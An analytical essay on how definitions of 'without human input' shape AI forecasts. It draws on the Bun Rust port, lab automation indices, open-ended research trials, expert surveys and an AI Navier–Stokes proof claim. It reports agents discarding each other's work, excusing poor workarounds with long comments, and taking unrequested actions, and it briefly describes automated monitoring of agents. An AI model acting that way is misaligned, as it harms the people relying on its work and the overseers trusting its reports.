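By late 2026, LLMs with tools could answer hard exam questions, rewrite large programs and run experiments for days. Whether they did so "without human input" depends on how people set them up and on how much autonomy the forecast question requires. The table below applies the working definition to four common set-ups. A "yes" means that such systems have completed at least some tasks in that way, though they may not be able to do every task or do any of them reliably.

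| Set-up | Task-level autonomy | Project-level autonomy | Open-ended autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model answering one prompt | Yes, if the result is text | No | No |
| Chat assistant with search, code and calculator | Yes, if the user sends only the request | No | No |
| Coding agent left to work for hours | Yes, on some tasks | Contested | No |
| Fleet of research agents under supervision | Contested | No, while people direct it | No |

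None of the four has open-ended autonomy, because people choose their goals and keep their computers running.

### A single request

Suppose an engineer pastes the online shop's faulty tax calculation and the customer's complaint into a model without tools, and the model replies with a corrected version. The model qualifies if the task was to write a corrected calculation, because the engineer contributed nothing after setting the task. But if the task was to repair the shop, she did part of it herself by finding the faulty file, copying in the new code and running the tests.

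A chat assistant with tools can do more of a task by itself. Mythos Preview scored 64.7% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and nobody helped it between receiving a question and answering it. Everyday use of a chat assistant often doesn't qualify, because users correct its drafts and supply facts it missed.

Carlini's definition of an AI system includes LLMs, so current LLMs can qualify. But they may not qualify for every task, since an LLM that answers an exam question alone may still need a person's help to port a large program.

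### The port of Bun

Bun is a tool for running and testing JavaScript software. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to release memory themselves, and their mistakes in doing so caused leaks and crashes. Rust, another language, prevents many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes having Claude translate the program into Rust in May 2026.

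The Zig code ran to 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Over 11 days, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 worked through about 50 workflows, with up to 64 copies of the model running at once. Typically, one copy did a piece of work, two others looked for mistakes in it without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and another fixed them. The finished Rust version passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms.

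Sumner estimates that the port cost about $165,000 and that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. At $60 an hour and 2,000 hours each, they would have earned $360,000, so the port could meet a cost limit based on wages.

The agents worked alone for long stretches. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that they translated the whole program in about two days and fixed some 1,600 compilation errors in the new code in about 12 hours.

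However, Sumner planned and supervised the agents' work. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began using commands that hid or discarded one another's unfinished work, so he had Claude forbid those commands in the workflow's instructions. When the work went too slowly, he divided it among four separate copies of the code. Later he noticed agents writing long comments to excuse poor workarounds, and told the reviewing agents to reject them. He spent most of the 11 days reading outputs and having Claude change the workflows when he found problems.

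Considered as a single task, the port doesn't show task-level autonomy, because Sumner corrected the process while it was running. It doesn't show project-level autonomy either, since he chose the stages and decided when the result was good enough. He sent few messages compared with the million lines the agents added, but that ratio understates his contribution, because without the ban on those commands the agents might have kept destroying each other's work.

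Many smaller tasks within the port probably do qualify. For each failing test, one agent proposed a repair, two criticised it and another applied the corrections. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days, too quickly for Sumner to have helped with most of the repairs individually. The evidence that resolves a question about porting a whole program as no could therefore resolve a question about repairing a failing test as yes.

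The port was also unusually easy to check without people. The Rust code was supposed to do exactly what the Zig code did, and the tests made more than a million checks of whether it did, but 19 known faults still got through. In one, the agents had left a temporary value of 64 where the original code had 2,048. That cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the new limit.

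Bun's team fixed all 19 faults. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the port's success. But he also quotes a developer at another company, Prisma, who had problems with memory leaks that the Rust version solved.

### Anthropic's automation index

Agents work on a much larger scale inside Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic created a measure of how much of its AI research and development (R&D) Claude does, called the R&D Automation Index, and published it that September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

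The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation:

- AL0: AI isn't involved.
- AL1 and AL2: AI assists people.
- AL3: AI collaborates, and can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- AL4: AI "leads", and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI works fully autonomously. It can identify a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

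In August, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5.

AL5 is close to project-level autonomy, so by Anthropic's own account its agents haven't reached that level in any area the index measures. AL4 is harder to compare with task-level autonomy, because work can fit AL4 even if a person corrects it. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run has slowed down. Claude finds the cause and writes a fix, but she deletes a mistaken line before the fix goes in. This fits AL4, because Claude did most of the task from a high-level prompt, but it doesn't show task-level autonomy, because the researcher corrected the result. If she had only watched, it would have done both. The 26% therefore isn't the share of R&D that Claude did without human input.

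Claude also produced the ratings. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude investigated how each kind of task was being done, and a separate Claude model then assigned the level.

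Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The raters might be too generous to Claude. The records could also mislead an impartial rater, because a researcher who deletes one bad line may never mention it on Slack. Outside experts could test for both problems by watching a random sample of tasks and rating them independently.

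The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how much changed. If Claude's share of a typical task rose from 70% to 80%, and raters said it "led" once its share passed 75%, the index could go from near zero to near 100%. Since most of Anthropic's work is already at AL3, another small improvement could raise the index sharply again.

Most of the security monitoring of these agents is automatic. A program checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Other software reviews what the agents have done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. A program that blocks an action isn't human input, so an agent can have task-level autonomy under this monitoring. Whether it does depends mainly on the researchers who assign and correct its work.

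### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's figure is closer to what a forecaster needs because it measures human intervention. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

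That share leaves out the failures. Suppose the agents attempted 100 such tasks and succeeded at 60. People would have intervened in more than 30 of the successes, so the agents would have succeeded alone in fewer than 30 of the 100 attempts. A forecaster who took "under half" as the rate of autonomous success would overestimate it.

The fleet's cell for task-level autonomy is contested because some of its tasks probably qualify, but the companies' headline claims also cover work that people corrected. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in three stages, based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. AI first speeds up researchers' work, then handles parts of it alone while people keep control of the high-level direction, and finally carries out complete cycles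 of research. OpenAI's intern fits the middle stage.

### A doubling without autonomy

In November 2026, METR published the results of an outside investigation at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports METR's central estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to R&D probably explains most of the acceleration.

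Readers can't fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even if the estimate is right, AI can double the speed of work without being autonomous. Suppose each of a team's projects takes 100 hours of human work, and AI does 50 of those hours of work in negligible time. The team then finishes projects twice as fast, although a person still chooses, directs and checks each one.

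The distinction also matters for thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A question about that threshold could therefore resolve as yes while a question about AI doing research without human input resolved as no.

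### Research with almost no human direction

A supervised fleet can't show how well its agents would do alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving agents research questions and leaving nearly all the decisions to them. The questions came from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the structure of the "personas" that LLMs adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a table of data differs too much from the data a model is suited to.

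For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had five days, later extended to six, to write a paper worthy of a top conference. It had a computer with full web access, $3,000 for using the model and further credit for running experiments. It could delegate work to other agents and ask several AI reviewers to criticise its drafts. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

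The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced formatted papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to those the original researchers had tried first, and dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. In the study of personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other study, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model that didn't work and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

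In their own reviews, the agents raised many of the same problems and never recommended acceptance. They responded to the reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing direction. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding scaffold, failed in similar ways.

People intervened three times. They fixed a fault in the scaffold, gave the agents an extra day after the agents submitted drafts they had rated below the standard, and asked for a more readable rewrite. A strict resolver would count the extra day and the rewrite request as breaking the rule against human input. But neither is likely to have made the papers worse, so the agents would almost certainly have failed without them too.

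These runs are why the coding agent's cell for project-level autonomy is contested. Apart from the three interventions, each agent chose its own hypotheses, experiments and checks within a goal that people had set. If project-level autonomy only means working this way, current agents nearly have it. But a question about whether an AI system will do X requires the agent to succeed, and these agents did not succeed.

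Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own methods. The experiment had no human comparison, and a skilled person with only six days might also have failed, since the original researchers had worked on their questions for months. Still, lack of time or money doesn't fully explain the result, because both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

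The failures are consistent with the success with Bun, because the agents there had a million checks to detect errors in their code and Sumner to correct their approach. AI has also improved quickly at reproducing published research, where the right answer is already known. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on CORE-Bench, a test that supplies a paper's code and data, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a measurable score. If most of it is improving scores, agents could greatly speed up AI development while still failing at the kind of research Kirgis and colleagues tested.

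### How much a prompt may contain

If every prompt counted as human input, no AI system would qualify. Prompting is a more persuasive reason to exclude a system when the prompt contains part of the work. The programmer Willison (2026) called the Bun port "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and Sumner did much of that engineering, including the guide he prepared with Claude.

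Kirgis and colleagues had a workable rule for this problem. They gave the agents general advice about machine-learning research but none specific to either question, so the instructions couldn't contain part of the answer. The Bun port would break that rule even if Sumner had done nothing after the agents started, because his guide was specific to Bun.

A more generous rule would allow whatever briefing a human professional would receive for the same job. If Sumner had hired an outside engineer for the port, the two would presumably have spent a few hours talking about the code, so the guide would count as part of setting the task. Sumner's later corrections would still count as human input.

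The generous rule suits forecasts about employment, since employers also brief human workers. For forecasts about general ability, the stricter rule is better, because a system that needs a new expert guide for every job isn't very general.

### Acting without permission

Several times in 2026, AI agents took actions that nobody had asked for or approved, which could look like the clearest evidence of autonomy.

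They do show that an agent can take a series of steps without human input, and sometimes that it has a dangerous skill. But a forecaster usually needs to know whether the agent can complete a particular task, and an agent that does something else instead has failed at it. Bun's agents discarded one another's work without being told to, and needed more human input as a result. An agent can also fail while behaving honestly. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better.

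The exception is a forecast about the unauthorised action itself, such as "Will an AI agent break into a company's network without instructions to do so by 2028?" The lack of permission is then part of the event being forecast, so the resolver would have to check that nobody had prompted the agent to attack, even indirectly.

### One success or many

Some people would also refuse to count autonomy that works only occasionally, and LEAP's scenario question has a reliability rule of this kind.

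Kirgis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a system called The AI Scientist-v2 generated three papers for blind review at a 2025 conference workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold. A forecasting question asking whether an AI system would write a paper good enough for a workshop by the end of that year could have resolved as yes because of that one paper. It would have resolved as no if it had required most of the system's papers to reach the threshold.

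A single acceptance is weak evidence. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

It is clearer to count an LLM with tools as an AI system and put the required success rate in the forecast question than to make reliability part of the definition. If reliability were part of the definition, the same LLM would be an AI system when it multiplied two numbers with a calculator but not when it began a research project.

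For example, a question could require a developer to register ten papers in advance and have at least five accepted. If each paper independently had a one-in-three chance of acceptance, the developer would have about a 21% chance of meeting that standard, compared with a 98% chance of having at least one paper accepted.

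## How the definition moves forecast dates

A stricter definition of success makes a forecast date later, sometimes by decades for general AI. The clearest evidence comes from a survey that randomly assigned similar experts to differently worded questions.

### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about the "full automation of labor", which is reached when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". For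 both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to think about feasibility, not adoption.

The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, and of machines doing every occupation by 2116.

These dates are hard to reconcile because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do each of an accountant's tasks better and more cheaply than she can, they can do her job. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, and it might come sooner, since the definition of full automation only requires that suitable machines "could be built".

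In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some participants received the question about tasks and others the one about occupations, so the gap could arise without any respondent contradicting himself. The analysis used 1,714 answers to the task question and 774 to the occupation question. Because participants were assigned at random, the two groups should have held similar views about AI, so the gap must come mostly from the questions.

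The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations depends on the probability chosen. Each respondent gave three answers, each pairing a year with a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the fitting and averaging both involve judgement. At 10%, the dates are only ten years apart, 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. After 2037, the curve for occupations rises by only about half a percentage point a year, so a ten-point difference in probability moves the date by about 20 years.

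Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but suggest some possibilities. Respondents may not think of occupations as bundles of tasks. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents also answered the question about all occupations after giving dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and naming a job they expected to be among the last to be automated.

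The assumption about disruption probably explains little of the difference. The forecast for tasks reaches 50% in 2047, when the forecast for occupations is at about 15% (interpolating linearly between its 10% and 50% dates). Even if a disruption ruled out automation completely, respondents would have to put the chance of disruption at 70% to explain the whole difference (0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15). That seems far too pessimistic for a typical AI researcher.

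The earlier questions are a better explanation. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate has a particular obstacle in mind, while someone asked about "every task" may not think of one. Respondents may also have associated occupations with manual work, or with employers' reluctance to replace staff, even though they were told to ignore adoption. The survey didn't test any of these explanations separately.

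The word "unaided" can't explain the gap, because it is in both definitions. Neither defines it, so respondents may have differed on whether a person could check the machine's work. Since no group received the same question without the word, the survey doesn't show how many years a ban on human help adds to a forecast.

The survey was more explicit about some narrower tasks. Seven tasks that it added in 2023 had to be done without human input after the initial instructions, which amounts to task-level autonomy. For one of them, wiring a new house, the machine would get a one-sentence description and the same information as a human electrician.

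The answer format also changed the forecast date, even though the definition was the same. Half the respondents gave the years in which high-level machine intelligence would reach probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in about 2040. The other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years, in about 2057. The question about occupations also used both formats, so the format doesn't explain the 69-year gap.

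A large gap between tasks and occupations has appeared in every round of the survey:

| Survey conducted | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The date to cite for every task is therefore now 2042 instead of 2047, though the 1,580 respondents answered nearly two years before publication. Portfolio reports that the researchers still can't explain the gap between the two questions. From 2016 to 2024, the date for every task moved 19 years earlier, which is much less than that gap in any single round.

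### Two Metaculus questions on the same day

On 26 July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for the easier question, about "weakly general" AI, and October 2032 for the harder one, a little over four years later. About 1,800 people had answered the easier question and about 1,900 the harder one. Both groups used the same platform and had access to the same news, so the difference in criteria is the most likely cause of most of the gap, although neither group was a random sample.

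Both questions require a single system to do everything on a list, so the date depends on whichever item takes longest. Adding an item can only delay the date. If two items each have an independent 50% chance of being feasible by 2030, the chance that both are is 25%.

Of the harder question's requirements, assembling the model car is the most likely to cause delay, because it takes robotics and the easier question has no physical task. The harder question's more demanding Turing test could also add time. The medians don't show how much delay each requirement adds, and forecasters might have disagreed about that even if they had all forecast 2032.

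Dates can also get later while AI improves. In March 2025, the median for Anthony's easier question was October 2026, with the middle half of the forecast running from September 2025 to May 2029. By July 2026, the median had slipped by 22 months. The question's title asks when such a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so one possible reason is that forecasters had become less sure that anyone would run all four tests on one system, or that the resolver would accept the result.

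AI Impacts counts each of its narrower tasks as "feasible" once a well-resourced company could build a system to do it within a year, even if no company chooses to. If companies lose interest in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Metaculus date can slip indefinitely without changing the feasibility date.

### LEAP's two descriptions of AGI

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI existed. It then asked them what year they expected this to happen, assuming that it did.

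According to the main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's article, AGI meant a commercially available system that met two criteria:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

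The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the probability at 80%. Assuming the event happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance has an overall probability of 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens around 2057 on the experts' figures. This calculation is rough because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people. In 2023, AI Impacts instead kept respondents who answered "never" in the average and entered their date as 100 million years away, so its dates already allow for the chance that the milestone never arrives.

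A footnote to the article describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system that was better than 95% of lawyers but worse than the best would meet the main text's standard of skill but not the footnote's. A system that beat the best people at nearly all office tasks but was useless at air traffic control would satisfy only the footnote, because the main text requires success in every occupation. The footnote also omits the cost limit.

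The article doesn't reproduce the question as panelists saw it, so there is some doubt about which description they used. It was probably the one in the main text, which has the precise thresholds typical of LEAP's questions, and the article reports the 80% probability as "according to this definition". The footnote looks like a loose summary or a leftover from an earlier draft. Until the institute clarifies this, anyone quoting 2050 should give the main text's criteria and mention the discrepancy.

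The panel's conditional date for AGI is 20 years later than its experts' date for eight-hour software tasks. Both could be reported as "AI matching professionals", but AGI here covers every office job rather than a set of software tasks.

### A lower requirement for the "automated coder"

A forecaster can also change the level of performance he requires. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when an "automated coder" will be able to do all of an AI company's coding. To connect this milestone to data, he estimates the time horizon such a system would need. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published with Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead in April 2026, he cut that requirement from three years to one. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

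The lower requirement explains only part of that move. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings (2^1.6 ≈ 3). The update put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, so skipping those doublings accounts for six or seven months of the total change of about a year and a half. If horizons grow faster as AI helps build better AI, skipping them accounts for even less.

The rest has to come from other causes, such as evidence of faster progress. A small change in the growth rate has a large effect over many doublings. A two-hour horizon has to double ten times to reach about 2,000 hours, or one working year. If each doubling took four months instead of five, the system would get there ten months sooner, which is a bigger change than the lower requirement makes.

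Kokotajlo changed his mind about which time horizon would indicate that a system could do all the coding, but he kept that ability as the definition of an automated coder. If a forecasting question had used a three-year horizon as its criterion, though, lowering it to one year would have changed the event being forecast. A system with an 18-month horizon would meet the revised criterion but not the original.

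His mid-2028 forecast may already be outdated. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update from the same group titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, is yet another milestone, so 2027 doesn't simply replace mid-2028.

### Definitions, forecasters and dates of asking

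In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement about AI's future.

Their review compares eight kinds of definition. "Transformative AI", for instance, has to change the economy or society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. "Top-human-expert-dominating AI" has to match or beat the best professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks, whether or not anyone uses it. Another definition requires a system to form and pursue complex goals without people specifying the methods. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system could do most economically valuable work and still lack that kind of autonomy.

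They also separate three stages: a capability exists, organisations use it, and it measurably changes society. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

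The review itself mixes up definitions. It says that AI Impacts' "full automation of labor" requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey told respondents to ignore adoption. It also describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do "most human professions" as well as a typical person. That definition comes from an older survey and is much easier to meet than doing every task better and more cheaply than people. A reader who relied on these descriptions would think the 69-year gap had an obvious cause. Some survey respondents probably made similar mistakes, since even specialists writing about definitions did.

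The forecasts in this table differ in more than their definitions:

| Forecast | When people answered | What AI must do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Every task, including physical ones | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Every occupation, including physical ones | 2098 |
| Metaculus, easier question | By July 2026 | Four tests, none of them physical | August 2028 |
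| Metaculus, harder question | By July 2026 | A longer list, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every office job | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | All of an AI company's coding | Mid-2028 |

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting platforms tend to give earlier dates than expert surveys because their questions need narrow targets to be resolvable, and narrow targets are easier to reach. The table is consistent with this. LEAP's conditional date is about 18 years later than the date for Metaculus's harder question, even though only the Metaculus question requires a robot. This is probably in part because LEAP's definition covers every office job. But Metaculus forecasters may also expect faster progress than LEAP's experts, and the table can't show how much each explanation contributes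 to the gap.

Forecast dates can vary a great deal depending on who answers. On LEAP's question about eight-hour software tasks, everyone was given the same definition, but the superforecasters' median date was two years earlier than the experts' and the public's was seven years later. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others. A ten-year difference between two surveys could therefore come entirely from who took part.

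Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on an October 2026 survey in which the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Cybernews's definition is looser than LEAP's, which probably explains some of the difference from 2050. But the survey was small, took place five months after LEAP's and questioned different people. It also asked for respondents' own opinions, while LEAP asked when a majority of its panel would agree.

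AI Impacts' random assignment rules out most of these alternatives, because the groups came from the same pool of researchers and answered in the same weeks. But the comparison measures the effect of everything that differed between the questions, including the instruction about disruption and the earlier questions about particular jobs. It also doesn't show which date is closer to the truth. Both could be wrong, and the 17-year effect of the answer format is a reason not to treat either as a precise prediction.

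To measure how a ban on human input affects forecast dates, a survey would have to vary only that condition. It could ask one random group when "unaided" machines will be able to do every task, and another when machines will be able to do so with a person correcting them for up to an hour a week. If both groups got the same instructions, preceding questions and answer format, any difference in their dates beyond chance would be the effect of the ban.

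## One event under several wordings: AI and the Millennium Prize Problems

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions in mathematics. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, has offered $1 million for the solution of each. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

Several similar forecasting questions ask about AI solving another Millennium Prize Problem. When OpenAI announced a proof in September 2026, the answer to each depended on its wording.

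### Four questions about one milestone

LEAP asked its panelists how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave 60% for 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, describes the criteria. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. AI counts as having substantially assisted if five mathematicians in the field would agree that its contribution was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI.

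Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is stricter about human input, because the system has to work independently. A peer-reviewed mathematics journal also has to publish the result. A proof that the problem is undecidable, meaning that the accepted axioms can't settle it, counts too.

An older Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), depends on order as well as ability. If people solve one of the remaining problems before AI does, the answer is no, even if AI solves another a week later.

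The most detailed rules on human help are in Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* People may design, train and fine-tune the model, but the AI must produce the final argument autonomously, with "no new mathematical insights" from people.

| Question | Human input | Credit | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Allowed, if AI's part is substantial | AI can share it with people | The Clay Institute accepts it |
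| Metaculus, "operating independently" | Not allowed, but the title doesn't define independence | AI alone | A peer-reviewed journal publishes it |
| Metaculus, "next" | Not specified in the title | "By AI" | Not specified in the title |
| Manifold | Building and training the model, but no mathematical ideas | AI must produce the final argument | A peer-reviewed paper or Clay's acceptance |

None of these wordings mentions tools, so an agent could presumably run code and search the literature. None mentions cost either.

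Requiring the AI to work independently should lower the probability, but the forecasts don't show this. In August 2025, the 18 people who had answered Metaculus's "operating independently" question had a median date of August 2035 and gave a 75% chance by October 2044. Interpolating between those dates gives about 65% by the end of 2040, slightly more than LEAP's experts gave for an event that allows human help. The Metaculus group was tiny and may have been more optimistic about AI. LEAP's question also has a delay built into it, which would lower the probability for any given date.

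### The two-year wait

The Clay Institute considers a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) reports that if the institute then thinks the solution deserves a detailed look, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the problem, and that it can still decide to give no prize.

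Mayland found the two-year rule in the fine print. For LEAP's question to resolve as yes by 2027, someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, so he answered 2%. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20% for 2030, and Mayland thought Clay's rules might have lowered their forecasts.

Suppose another forecaster had foreseen in 2025 that AI would produce a correct proof the following September, but hadn't read Clay's rules. She might have answered 90% for 2027. When the question resolves as no, her Brier score will be 0.81 and Mayland's will be 0.0004 (lower is better), even though the other forecaster knew more about the future of AI.

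The wait can also be much longer than two years. For the Poincaré conjecture, seven years passed between publication and Clay's announcement. With the same delay, a paper published in 2027 would get a decision in 2034, too late for LEAP's 2030 date but in time for 2040.

### What OpenAI claimed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The prize problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI said in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, that an internal system had proved it doesn't, because the flow can in a finite time develop a singularity, a point where its speed becomes infinite.

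In the example described in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), a smooth force sets a fluid at rest moving, and a vortex spirals inward, spinning faster as its core shrinks. Clay's official description lists four statements, A to D, and proving any one is enough to solve the problem. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, the two that say a smooth flow can break down.

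Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account. On 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved, and they launched agents on all the open prize problems. The agents reached their Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, after about 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and 130 billion tokens of output. That many tokens would cost about $6.5 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI used a different, unreleased model whose cost it hasn't published.

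People built the system, chose the problems and decided how much computing to use. The Pioneer reports that they increased the number of agents from about 100 to as many as 10,000. The agents ran code and used stored material from the internet, according to Mint. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls them autonomous but also says that they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. If that direction ended when the agents started, the run had task-level autonomy, but it might also have included advice on which ideas to pursue. A resolver would need the log of what people sent to the agents, because the count of messages among the agents wouldn't show whether people gave such advice.

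A less direct contribution is also in dispute. The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had worked on related problems for almost a year using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions, which contained their drafts, and says he got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

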